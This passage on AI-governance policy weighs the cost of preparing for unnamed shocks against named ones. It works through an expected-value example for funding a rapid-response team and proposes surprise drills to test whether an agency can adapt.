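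Preparing for unnamed shocks uses money that could go to present problems. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn that the usual argument for precaution, that being unprepared would be worse than being overprepared, can justify almost any level of spending.

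General preparedness can also become an excuse for vague analysis. A team that hasn't worked out how a funding shock would affect its plan can still call the plan "adaptive". That claim can't turn out to be wrong, so it doesn't help anyone choose between plans.

The review addresses the cost by favouring investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This is sensible, but nearly any agency could describe its budget that way. A stricter test is how much of the cost the named shocks justify. Suppose a rapid-response team costs $100 million a year. Officials estimate a 9% yearly chance of a funding shock in which the team would save $500 million, and a 10% yearly chance of a leadership crisis in which it would save $400 million. The expected savings total $85 million a year.

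Expected savings from unnamed shocks then have to cover only the remaining $15 million. If the team would save $500 million in a typical unnamed shock, it breaks even when such shocks have a 3% chance of happening each year. The designer can compare that 3% with the probability assigned to the residual category to help decide whether the team is worth funding. If expected savings from the named shocks had covered only $10 million, the case for the team would depend almost entirely on events that nobody could describe, and officials should be much more sceptical.

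Vagueness is easier to deal with, because an agency can test whether it is adaptable. Someone outside the agency invents an event, presents it to the staff without warning, and times how long they take to identify which of their plans no longer work. If they take three weeks and the leading lab's next release is in two, the agency isn't ready.
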